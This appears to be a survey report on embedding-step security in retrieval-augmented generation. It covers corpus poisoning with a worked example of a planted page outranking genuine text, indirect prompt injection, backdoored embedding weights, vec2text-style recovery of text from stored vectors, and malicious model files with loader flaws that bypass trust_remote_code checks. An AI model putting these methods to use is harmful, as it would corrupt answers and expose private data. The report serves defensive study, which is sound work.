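# Security of the embedding step in retrieval-augmented generation: model supply chain, input sanitisation and data protection

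## How documents become vectors and where the process can be attacked

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a design in which a language model answers questions using passages fetched from a document store. A research team at Facebook, now Meta, introduced it in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey of RAG security research by Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026). A language model's training doesn't cover later events or an organisation's private files, so the model may answer questions about either with fluent but false statements ("hallucinations"). With RAG, an organisation can give the model access to its contracts, manuals or case notes without retraining it, and can update that information by replacing files.

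Retrieval usually depends on embeddings. An embedding, or vector, is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a piece of text. A neural network called an embedding model produces these lists and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Papers also call it an encoder or, within RAG, a retriever. It is usually much smaller than the language model that writes the answer, and users rarely know it is there, but every document has to pass through it.

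### One document, from file to answer

Suppose an employer wants its staff to be able to ask questions about an eighty-page handbook stored as a PDF. Ingestion, the process of making the handbook searchable, starts with a program that extracts whatever text the file contains, which can differ from what a person sees on the page.

Software then cuts the text into chunks, passages that are each embedded and stored as a unit. Chunk size is a compromise because, as Mu and colleagues explain, a chunk that is too large buries its central idea among other material, and one that is too small splits an idea up. A handbook of this length might yield three hundred chunks. The embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, and a vector database stores the vectors, often alongside the text. *Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) describes ingestion as an offline process. It runs before anyone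 has asked a question, so no user is there to notice anything odd.

Some weeks later an employee types "How long is parental leave?" The same embedding model turns the question into a vector, and the database returns the "top k" chunks, the small number (five, for example) whose vectors lie nearest to it. A reranker, a second model that compares the question with each candidate more closely, may then reorder them. Many systems also combine vector search with full-text search, which Mu and colleagues call the mainstream approach, so retrieval does not always depend on vector similarity alone. Finally, software pastes the text of the selected chunks into a prompt next to the employee's question, and the language model writes an answer.

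The vectors only determine which text the language model receives, and are never passed to the model themselves. If a handbook passage ranks too low, the model doesn't receive it and can't use it to answer the employee's question.

### How the database measures nearness

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a question vector q and a chunk vector c with three numbers each, it is

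cos(q, c) = (q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + q₃c₃) / (‖q‖ × ‖c‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, each of which is the square root of the sum of that vector's squared entries. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

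Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the calculation. In this example, the question about parental leave has the vector (1, 2, 2), whose length is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. Three chunks of the handbook compare with it as follows.

| Chunk | Vector | Length | Dot product with the question | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parental leave | (2, 3, 6) | 7 | 2 + 6 + 12 = 20 | 20/21 ≈ 0.952 |
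| Sick pay | (6, 2, 3) | 7 | 6 + 4 + 6 = 16 | 16/21 ≈ 0.762 |
| Parking | (6, −3, 2) | 7 | 6 − 6 + 4 = 4 | 4/21 ≈ 0.190 |

The parental leave chunk correctly ranks first. Instead of cosine similarity, some databases rank by the dot product alone or by the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between vectors. If the embedding model scales all its vectors to length 1, as many do, the three measures give the same ranking. Otherwise they can disagree, because doubling every entry of a vector doubles its dot product with the question but doesn't change the cosine.

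Someone with permission to upload files could add a page worded so that its vector is (4, 7, 4). The vector's length is 9, its dot product with the question is 4 + 14 + 8 = 26, and its cosine similarity is 26/27 ≈ 0.963. The new page would go to the top of the list, with the genuine chunk unaltered in second place. This would not be a database error, because the formula doesn't take into account who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

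Mu and colleagues set out two conditions for corpus poisoning, the planting of documents written to be retrieved and to mislead. The text must be similar enough to the target question to rank among the top k results, and once in the prompt, it must lead the language model to give the attacker's answer despite the model's prior knowledge. If k is five, the text also has to compete with four other passages, some of which may be correct. A defender can therefore stop the attack during either retrieval or generation.

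### What an attacker can reach

An attack on a RAG system can make it retrieve the wrong passages and answer from them, which harms its integrity, or let someone read text they had no right to read, which harms its confidentiality. The harm an attacker can cause at the embedding step depends largely on whether they can access the model file, the documents, the embedding service or the vector store.

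Organisations that run their own embedding model commonly download it from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face. An attacker who can alter the file, or persuade the victim to download a different one, may be able to cause both harms. Some file formats can run code when loaded, and that code can read whatever the machine can read. The weights, which are the trained network's numerical parameters, may also hide a backdoor that makes retrieval go wrong only on inputs the attacker has chosen, so ordinary tests do not reveal it. An attacker who cannot change the model still benefits from having a copy. Access to the weights, called white-box access, lets the attacker privately compute a text's vector and keep rewording the text until its vector is close to that of a chosen question. The page with the vector (4, 7, 4) could have been produced this way. With black-box access, the attacker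 can only send inputs and see outputs, so the search is slower.

Documents are the easiest part of the system for attackers to reach, because the system is built to take them in. Ammann and colleagues note that attackers may add, change or remove entries in the store directly, but where a system collects material from outside sources, they can edit the source instead. Attackers need no access to the language model's weights. These attacks mainly damage integrity, but they can also compromise confidentiality when a planted document contains instructions addressed to the language model (indirect prompt injection) and the model has tools to carry them out, for instance by calling an outside system.

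When an organisation uses a hosted embedding model, it sends its chunks to the provider as readable text, which an intruder or dishonest employee there could read directly. Someone who controls the service could also disrupt retrieval by returning false vectors, although this is harder than reading the text. Any other customer of the service has black-box access to the same model and can use it to test hostile documents.

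An attacker who can write to the vector store can do everything that planting documents allows, without having to pass any checks at ingestion. Read access exposes the text immediately if the database stores it alongside the vectors. If the database holds only vectors, the attacker has to attempt embedding inversion, the reconstruction of text from its embedding. Such attempts have succeeded well enough for Ammann and colleagues to conclude that embeddings need the same protection as the original data. When several customers or departments share a database, material can also leak from one to another, as SC Media explained in a series on security risks in language-model applications.

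### Disclosure during embedding

In a risk assessment published in May 2025, Ammann, Ott, Landolt and Lehmann list eleven risks, numbered R0 to R10, and pair them with thirteen mitigations. A user can exploit several of these risks through the chat window alone, for example by coaxing the system into revealing stored documents or by working out whether a particular record is in the store (membership inference). R5, "Retrieval Data Disclosure during embedding", covers any unintended exposure of the documents while the system is turning them into vectors. Ammann et al. single it out because the entire dataset passes through this step. Using an outside provider raises the risk further.

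Using a hosted embedding model discloses more text than prompting does (R6). When the employee asks about parental leave, the company that hosts the language model receives perhaps five chunks of the handbook, but the company that hosts the embedding model received all three hundred before anyone asked a question, including those that no question will ever retrieve. It also receives every question, since questions need vectors too. An organisation that switches embedding models has to send the whole collection again, because vectors from different models are not comparable.

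The mitigations that Ammann and colleagues mark against the risks closest to embedding fall into two separate groups.

| Risk | Mitigations marked |
|---|---|
| R3: Embedding inversion | Anonymisation, pseudonymisation, synthetic data, self-hosted models, added noise |
| R5: Disclosure during embedding | Anonymisation, pseudonymisation, synthetic data, self-hosted models, exposure minimisation |
| R8: Knowledge corruption (corpus poisoning) | Access limits, stricter system instructions, input validation, evaluation, distance threshold, summarisation, re-ranking |

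Anonymisation permanently removes identifying details, while pseudonymisation replaces them with substitutes that the organisation can later reverse. Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. All of these reduce the data an attacker could steal. The measures against corruption filter or outweigh hostile text, and none of them appears in the other two rows. An employer that removed every name from its handbook and ran all its models on its own machines would still be as vulnerable as before to a planted page about parental leave.

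The matrix is debatable in places. It does not mark access limits as a defence against inversion, although someone who cannot get the vectors has nothing to invert. Its crosses are unweighted, so a reader cannot tell a strong defence from a marginal one. Its authors say they drew partly on blog posts and industry reports because the research was so young. The matrix is more useful for surveying the dangers and defences than for judging how much each danger matters.

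The eleven risks also omit the possibility that the embedding model file is itself malicious. This gap matters because the most direct recommendation for R5 is self-hosting, which prevents leaks from a provider by not sending it any text. An organisation that self-hosts has to get a model from somewhere, usually a model hub, and then runs a stranger's file on a machine that holds all its documents. Self-hosting may still be the better choice, but it replaces a confidentiality risk at the provider with a supply-chain risk on the organisation's own systems, and the matrix records only the confidentiality risk.

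### Recognition by OWASP

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. Its lists have no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide by the software vendor Respan. OWASP's 2023 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models had no entry for embeddings. The 2025 edition, dated 18 November 2024, added one in eighth place, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. It covers flaws in how a system generates, stores and retrieves vectors, including both data leakage and poisoning. Its references include two papers on the leakage of information from embeddings and a report on a data-poisoning attack named ConfusedPilot.

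OWASP (2026) released the next edition on 3 August 2026, in which vector and embedding weaknesses fell to ninth. The entry's scope did not change, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Misinformation and runaway consumption of computing resources moved above it, and careless handling of model output moved below it.

This was also the first edition to take account of recorded incidents. OWASP's release page gives their number only as "thousands", but an article by the security company ReversingLabs has exact figures, citing Steve Wilson, the founder and co-chair of the OWASP project responsible for the list. The team gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail for its classifiers to sort. Invicti and Respan repeat both figures, but none of these sources includes the number of incidents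 that fell under vectors and embeddings.

Without that number, ninth place is weak evidence of how often attacks on embeddings happen. A vote among practitioners determined three-quarters of each ranking and the incident record determined one quarter, and the two could differ widely. Prompt injection ranked first but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that security teams fight it hard, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. There is no obvious reason to think teams fight embedding attacks as hard, but public records could still miss these attacks because a thief who copies a vector store reconstructs the text on their own computer, where the victim can't see it.

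The entry is also narrower than its title suggests. According to Respan's summary, it covers the geometry of the embedding space and the mechanics of similarity search, and it applies equally to other systems that search by similarity, such as the long-term memory of AI agents. OWASP lists other dangers of the embedding step under different entries. It puts misrepresented model files under supply chain, in fourth place, and tampering while embeddings are being created under data and model poisoning, in fifth. It also names embeddings as one of the channels for sensitive information disclosure, in second place.

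## Recovering text from stored vectors, 2020 to 2026

Some organisations keep only the vectors of sensitive documents, or send only vectors to a hosted database, because they believe this protects the text. They assume that an embedding keeps a passage's meaning but not its wording, so a thief would get only lists of numbers. The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* describes a company in this position. The company's privacy policy covers its customers' documents, but the vectors it sends to an outside provider "look to you like random numbers". Some privacy research made the same assumption. Song and Raghunathan's *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020) noted that several proposed schemes computed embeddings on the user's device to protect the text, then shared the embeddings with service providers.

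The belief that text cannot be recovered from vectors has some technical support. Many embedding models compute a vector for each token (a word or part of a word) and average these vectors, which loses information. Li, Xu and Song point out in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (2023) that different texts can therefore share a vector, so no method can recover the exact text in every case.

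An embedding vector has ample room for the exact wording of a short passage. A vector of 768 numbers, at 32 bits each, takes up 24,576 bits, while specifying 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 480 bits. How much of the wording survives depends on what the embedding model happened to preserve in training.

### From word lists to sentences

Song and Raghunathan measured how much of a sentence's text can be recovered from its vector. In their black-box attack, they embedded 200,000 sentences from novels with the model under attack, then trained a second network to predict from each vector which words the sentence contained. They tested this network on the vectors of 100,000 other sentences. Across several embedding models, the attacks recovered roughly 50% to 70% of the words. In the best case, 77% of the predicted words were correct and the network found 72% of the words in the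 sentences. Training on Wikipedia instead of novels lowered the score that combines these two measures by only two points, so an attacker doesn't need documents that closely resemble the victim's.

These attacks recovered words without their order, so even a complete list would not distinguish "Alice likes Bob" from "Bob likes Alice". Recovering 70% of the words may be less harmful than it sounds. When Li and colleagues reran the two black-box attacks on five embedding models, they recovered mostly stop words such as "the", "to" and "my", and fewer than 3% of named entities such as people, places and organisations.

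The generative embedding inversion attack (GEIA) trains a GPT-2-type language model to reconstruct a sentence from its vector. The model receives the vector in place of the first token and learns to continue with the original text. GEIA recovered around 40% of named entities in casual chat and around 15% in text based on Wikipedia. When it failed, it typically reproduced most of the sentence but got the important detail wrong. Given the vector of a question about the population of Fresno, it usually produced a question about a city's population, but missed the city's name seven times out of ten.

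Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* and came within 1% to 2% of GEIA's original scores. They also got better results from the older word-list attacks than Li and colleagues had reported, so GEIA's lead over earlier methods may be smaller than it first appeared.

### How vec2text works

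GEIA writes its answer once and never checks it. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, added a check. Anyone who can query the embedding model can embed a guess and see how close it comes to the stolen vector. If e is the stolen vector and φ the embedding model, the attacker wants the text x̂ whose own vector is most similar to e:

x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

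There are far too many possible texts to try them all, so their method, vec2text, uses two trained networks to guide the search.

1. The first network, the inverter, has learned from millions of texts and their vectors. It turns e into a first guess.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the embedding model and gets back its vector, ê.
3. The second network, the corrector, takes in the guess, e, ê and the difference e − ê, and writes a revised text.
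4. The attacker embeds the revised text and corrects it again, for up to 50 rounds.

Morris and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence from Wikipedia about a German artist, Nabo Gass. The name was correct from the start, and the other details changed as follows.

| Round | Birth date | Birthplace | Occupation | Similarity to the stolen vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
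| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The text from round 3 had every fact right and was missing only a comma. The text from round 2 had the wrong day and town but the same similarity score of 0.99, so high similarity alone doesn't guarantee correct details. A similarity of exactly 1 is much stronger evidence. Morris and colleagues found no sign that different texts with identical vectors were a problem in practice, so an attacker who reaches 1 can be confident of having recovered the original text without having seen it.

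Most of the recovery depends on embedding each new guess and giving the resulting vector to the corrector. In one test, 50 rounds of correction recovered 52.0% of passages exactly, but only 4.2% when the corrector did not have the vectors of its own guesses. The first guess had little effect. After 20 rounds, the method recovered 51.6% of passages with a proper first guess and 49.8% when the first guess was the word "the" repeated 32 times.

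The final improvement came from beam search, in which the attacker keeps several candidate texts in each round, embeds them all and carries forward those nearest to the target. In the paper's main test, this raised exact recovery from 40.6% to 92.0%.

The attack needs the stolen vector, text to train on and access to the embedding model. Access is often easy to get because many organisations use the same few models. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), which also surveys later methods, found that all of them required either access to the model or a set of leaked vectors with their texts.

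### The conditions behind the 92%

The 92% figure is often quoted without its conditions. It applies to Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens, or about 24 words, and embedded with GTR-base, an openly available model. The inverter had trained on five million passages from the same collection, cut to the same length. Against OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, a commercial model, the method exactly recovered 60.9% of web passages of about 32 tokens, but only 8.0% when the passages averaged 81 tokens.

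The embedding of a clinical note could reveal a patient's identity even when the note's exact wording can't be recovered. Morris and colleagues tested Vec2text on hospital notes in which fake names had replaced the real ones. They selected notes with at least one name, cut them to 32 tokens and embedded them with GTR-base. Vec2text recovered only 26% of the notes word for word, but it recovered 89% of full names. One of its mistakes was to change the surname "Arntson" to "Arpson". It did worst on detailed clinical vocabulary such as "hypoxic".

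However, a name makes up a large share of a 32-token note. It would be a much smaller part of what the vector encodes for a full page of notes, and Morris and colleagues did not test recovery on text that long.

### Replication

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran vec2text with the networks that Morris and colleagues had released. They recovered 94.0% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly, in a sample of 1,000, and 8.1% of the 81-token web passages. Both figures closely match the originals. The study confirms that the published attack works as described, but because they didn't train new networks, it provides less evidence about how easily an attacker could build one from scratch.

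Seputis and colleagues could not reproduce the 60.9% recovery rate that Morris and colleagues reported for short passages embedded with ada-002. Morris and colleagues had used an inverter trained on 32-token texts, which they never released. The released inverter, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 4.8%. Seputis and colleagues conclude that vec2text is sensitive to length and works best near the length it was trained on. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the same inverter performed almost perfectly on Quora questions, which average only 16 tokens. The questions were complete, but the passages had been cut off at 32 tokens, and their abrupt endings may have made them harder to recover.

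They also tried passwords, which have little meaning for an embedding to capture, using 1,000 from a 2015 leak at each of three levels of strength. Vec2text recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones from ada-002 vectors. It recovered none from GTR-base vectors, perhaps because that inverter had trained on less data. The ada-002 result is striking because the attack had no special training on passwords. But each password was embedded on its own, whereas in a RAG system it would more likely appear within a page of instructions.

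### Newer commercial models

The embedding models in those studies date from 2021 and 2022. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted vec2text to two later commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and compared them with GTR-base. They used 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces.

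| Category | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

The newer models were easier to invert than the old one in every category. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be chance, but the gap between 14.8% and 47.4% is unlikely to be. The cause is unclear because text-embedding-3-small has twice as many numbers per vector as GTR-base, but the models also differ in their training.

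"Health-related instructions" are prompts that people might type into a chatbot, not patient records. They were selected by keywords such as "symptom" and "doctor". Many follow stock patterns ("What are the symptoms of..."), which may be why vec2text did so well on them. Elaasar and Lopes warn against applying the 47.4% figure to medical text in general.

These percentages are also weak evidence of the most an attacker could recover. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and no beam search. Morris and colleagues had earlier used 50 rounds with beam search, and found that beam search raised exact recovery of short ada-002 passages from 14.8% to 60.9%. An attacker who used more rounds and beam search would probably do better against the newer models too.

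A small company could afford the attack. For text-embedding-3-small, the inverter took about 13 hours to train and the corrector about 48, on five NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each. Training for GTR-base took 32 hours in all, partly because that model ran locally. An attacker trains the networks once per embedding model and can then reuse them on any store that uses the same model. The attack itself took about 55 minutes per 800 texts on one card, or roughly four seconds per text.

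### Longer texts

These headline figures all come from texts shorter than a typical chunk. If the eighty-page handbook in the earlier example has 400 words a page, each of its three hundred chunks holds a little over a hundred words, or about 140 tokens. Embedding models accept much longer texts, often thousands of tokens.

Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on collections of texts with different average lengths, and Seputis and colleagues repeated several of those tests. The scores below are token F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many tokens the reconstruction shares with the original, regardless of order.

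| Collection | Average length in tokens | Original score | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 16 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Web passages (MS MARCO) | 72 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Wikipedia passages (Natural Questions) | 95 | 72.7 | 53.0 |
| News articles (TREC-News) | 128 | 51.5 | 36.4 |

The collections differ in more than length. For instance, the inverter was trained on MS MARCO, which helps its score there. Still, the decline is steep, and the replication found lower scores than the original on the two longest collections. Seputis and colleagues suspect that Morris and colleagues used different versions of the inverter and, in some tests, as few as 90 samples. Some of the remaining score is also easy to obtain. On the news articles, the uncorrected first guess scored 34.8 in the original study, and common words probably account for much of that.

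For texts longer than 128 tokens, the evidence concerns meaning more than wording. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed clinical trial abstracts averaging 304 tokens, then embedded each reconstruction and measured its similarity to the original's vector. The published version of vec2text scored 0.70, rising to 0.77 after further training on such abstracts. Their own system, which connects the vectors to a much larger language model, scored 0.87. *Rep2Text* (2025) found a similar pattern in a related kind of vector, taken from inside a language model. At 256 tokens, most of the exact wording was lost, but the topic was still recognisable.

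A reconstruction that scores 0.87 can still contain many errors, as the sentence about Nabo Gass shows, though similarity scores from different embedding models aren't strictly comparable. Ondov and colleagues also averaged the vectors of two real trials and had their system turn the result into an abstract for a trial that never took place. Two medically trained members of the team then tried to tell such abstracts from real ones, and picked the wrong one in 44% of pairs. An attacker who gets a convincing abstract out of a stolen vector therefore can't assume that its doses and patient numbers are real.

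### Whether vectors need the same protection as text

Morris and colleagues concluded that there is "a sort of equivalence between embeddings and raw data", and recommended giving both the same technical, and perhaps legal, protection. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, repeated this advice as a rule for anyone who stores embeddings of private data. Elaasar and Lopes are more guarded. They recommend access controls and retention policies "appropriate to the source text", and call for an explicit risk assessment.

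Calling vectors equivalent to their source text overstates what they contain. When run on ada-002 vectors of 81-token passages, the published attack recovers 8% of the passages word for word and most of the words in the rest. With longer chunks, an attacker recovers less and has trouble telling which details are right.

Similarity in meaning between the recovered and original text is also weaker evidence of leakage than it may appear. Every category of prose in Elaasar and Lopes' study scored above 87 out of 100 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity that compares the words of two texts in context. But they did not run the attack with the wrong vector or with no vector, so their results don't show how much of that score comes from the stolen vector and how much from general patterns of English the inverter learned in training.

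Researchers have done the least testing on the details that matter most in a leak. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure the recovery of names, numbers or other sensitive attributes. The 89% figure for full names comes from 32-token notes and an older open model. The password test is the closest to one on account numbers or salaries, but the passwords were embedded without surrounding text. Nobody in these studies attacked a working RAG store with chunks of ordinary size. Most of the work also concerns plain text stored as single vectors, although *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) extends it to stores built from page images, with many vectors per page.

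For data protection, treating stored vectors as equivalent to their source text is easier to defend, because an attacker doesn't always need the exact wording. Song and Raghunathan could identify who wrote a sentence from its vector using 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, performing 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), garbled reconstructions of emails from the energy company Enron still revealed what the emails were about.

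An attacker who already knows most of a text has an even easier task and needs no inverter. Suppose a company sends every employee the same salary letter, changing only the name and the amount. Someone with access to the embedding model could embed the letter with one employee's name and each plausible salary, then look for the version whose vector matches a stolen one. A long letter would offer little extra protection, because the attacker has to guess only the missing part. None of these studies tests this attack, but it relies on the same check that makes vec2text work.

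A thief can also keep stolen vectors until better recovery methods arrive. The share of short passages that could be recovered exactly rose from zero to 92% within three years. Adding random noise to vectors weakened vec2text in Morris and colleagues' own tests, but they had not trained the attack to cope with noise.

For most organisations the stricter rule is easy to follow, since the vectors usually sit in the same database as the text and can share its access controls. It matters more to those that delete documents but keep the vectors. Elaasar and Lopes note that a company may store only embeddings to comply with a policy of holding as little data as possible, and may still be holding text that someone could recover. An organisation that has to erase an employee's file should also erase the file's vectors.

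## Model files that run code when loaded, 2021 to 2026

Some embedding model formats mix the trained network's numbers with instructions, and a model usually comes with other files. Loading such a model can start an attacker's program before the model embeds any text. Developers who self-host a model often treat the download as passive data because a trained network consists mostly of numbers.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, traces the practice of hiding malware in model files to EvilModel, a 2021 research project that wrote malware into the low bits of the weights. Malware hidden this way does nothing until other software extracts and runs it, whereas code in a pickle file can run as soon as the file is loaded.

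### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to disk, and PyTorch, the software library behind most embedding models, has long used it for weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out as it reads the file, to rebuild the saved object. Some instructions look up a function by name and others call it. Python needs these to rebuild complicated objects, but by default it doesn't restrict which functions a file can call. An attacker can therefore include a call that runs commands on the computer, with all the permissions of the person loading the model. Hugging Face warns of this risk in its documentation, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*, a news report on two malicious models.

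Hugging Face developed safetensors as a safer format. Each file opens with a header that lists the name, size and position of every tensor (an array of weights), and everything after the header is numbers. The loader copies these numbers into memory without running any code from the file. Düzgün notes that it also rejects any file in which the listed tensors don't exactly fill the space after the header, so an attacker can't append a program to the end.

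Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio run models on ordinary computers using GGUF files, each of which holds a model's weights and settings. Some embedding models also come in this format. Loading a GGUF file doesn't involve pickle, but the loader ignores anything after the last tensor, so an attacker can hide a program there. GGUF files for chat models also contain a chat template, a small script that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. Programs such as llama.cpp run the template in a restricted engine that can't reach the operating system, but the template can still add text to the conversation without the user seeing it.

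### Code that comes with the model

A model download can include code that runs on the user's machine, even when the weights are in a safe format such as safetensors. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, has built-in code for common network designs and reads the model's config.json file to find out which one to use. Someone who invents a new design can publish their own Python code alongside the model. The `trust_remote_code` setting, which is off (`False`) by default, controls whether Transformers may download and run that code. When it is on, the publisher's code runs with the user's permissions.

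Several popular embedding models have needed `trust_remote_code`, the Transformers setting that lets a model's own code run when it is loaded. In 2024 Nomic, Jina AI and Alibaba told users to turn it on for nomic-embed-text-v1.5, jina-embeddings-v3 and gte-large-en-v1.5. The widely used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and BGE-M3 load without it because Transformers already supports their architectures. A model can stop needing the setting once Transformers adds built-in support for its architecture, so it is worth checking the current instructions before turning it on.

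Even if a publisher that asks users to enable the setting has good intentions, anyone who took over its account could replace the code. Users who load the latest version would then run the replacement.

### Scanners, safer defaults and ways around them

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware. One of its tools, Picklescan, checks pickle files for functions on a list of dangerous ones. In February 2025 ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that had passed the hub's scans. Their pickle files were broken, and Picklescan couldn't scan broken files properly. Python could still run the malicious code, because it carries out a pickle file's instructions in order and reached that code before the damaged part. heise online wrote that the model it described looked like a test of the technique and not a full attack.

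Even if Picklescan handled broken files correctly, it would still miss dangerous functions that aren't on its list. Researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, found unlisted functions that could also run code.

PyTorch's `weights_only` option allows only the functions needed to rebuild weights, so its developers don't have to anticipate each dangerous function. PyTorch made it the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. Snyk warned in *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting sentence-transformers package, versions [,3.1.0)* (2024) that sentence-transformers, a library for running embedding models, loaded PyTorch files without this protection before version 3.1.0.

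In April 2025 PyTorch's maintainers disclosed that in versions up to 2.5.1, a crafted file could run code even with `weights_only` on. Users who had turned the option on by hand in those versions, as security guides advised, were less safe than they believed. Version 2.6 also fixed this flaw.

### Flaws in the loading libraries, 2026

During 2026 researchers found several ways to run a model's code despite `trust_remote_code=False`. The most relevant to RAG was a flaw in sentence-transformers, which became public in July as CVE-2026-68770 (CVE numbers identify flaws in a public catalogue). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-68770* explains that the library skipped the `trust_remote_code` check for any model in a folder on the user's disk. If the model's files named a Python class from outside the library, sentence-transformers ran it even when the setting was `False`.

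The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2026-68770 Detail*, specifies that the attacker must be able to influence the folder's contents. An attacker can easily meet this condition by publishing a model repository that the user then copies. A user who downloaded a model, inspected it and loaded the local copy had less protection than someone who loaded it straight from the hub. VulnCheck's *sentence-transformers Arbitrary Code Execution on Local Model Load Despite trust_remote_code=False* rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

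Transformers, which sentence-transformers relies on, had a different problem. According to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*, the library copied every entry in a model's config.json into its own settings. One internal setting selects the code for attention, a step in the network's calculations. If config.json set this to the name of a Hugging Face repository, Transformers downloaded and ran a Python package from that repository without checking `trust_remote_code`. Hugging Face's developers had filtered the public version of this setting but overlooked the internal one.

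Hugging Face fixed the flaw on 4 March 2026, but the flaw's public CVE record dates from 24 May. Underhill (2026) reported it to a wider audience on 5 June in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*. The record, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security gives a narrower range, starting with version 4.56.0 of August 2025, because earlier releases lacked the vulnerable code.

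Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions over 27 weeks, but the attack worked only if the user had also installed an optional package called kernels, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Those installations may be unusually valuable to an attacker, though, because kernels is common on the graphics-card servers that companies use to run models. Pluto Security demonstrated the attack with a language model, but the faulty code handled model configurations in general, so the attack would probably have worked with a malicious embedding model too.

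A narrower flaw in Transformers involved LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), an entry in the model's configuration could override the user's `trust_remote_code=False`. Embedding models don't use LightGlue's code, but a repository advertised as an embedding model could in principle specify LightGlue in its configuration, which Transformers reads to choose the architecture.

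Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in another. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three resulting flaws that the security company Zafran described on 27 July. In the first, the check and the loader worked out the name of a code file differently, so the loader could run a file the check had missed. In the second, an attacker could get code past the check by changing the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between two requests that Diffusers made to the hub. The third had several variants, including one that bypassed the check for models loaded from a local folder, much as in sentence-transformers.

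RAG systems don't normally load their embedding models through Diffusers, so these flaws didn't affect them directly. Zafran also reported a related flaw in Transformers, and Hugging Face's security team acknowledged it.

CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026), a notice from a software-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a less serious case. Some text-generation models come with custom code for producing their output. Transformers saved this code to the user's disk before asking for consent and left it there if the user refused, but didn't run it without permission. CERT/CC is concerned that a later load of a trusted model might pick up the saved file where systems reuse a storage folder. The notice (VU#456290, 1 September) listed no fix.

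Embedding models don't generate text, so they don't need this function. CERT/CC adds that the usual functions for loading models and tokenisers, which embedding software does use, prompt the user for consent before downloading anything.

### Malware on the hub

These flaws show what an attacker could have done, but people have also uploaded malicious models. The most successful known example in 2026, described in HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), was a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter with nearly the same description as the original. It needed no flaw because its instructions told users to run a script, which installed a program that stole passwords and other data from Windows computers. The fake copy had more than 200,000 downloads when Hugging Face removed it in May. It was not an embedding model, but an attacker could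 copy the page of a popular embedding model just as easily.

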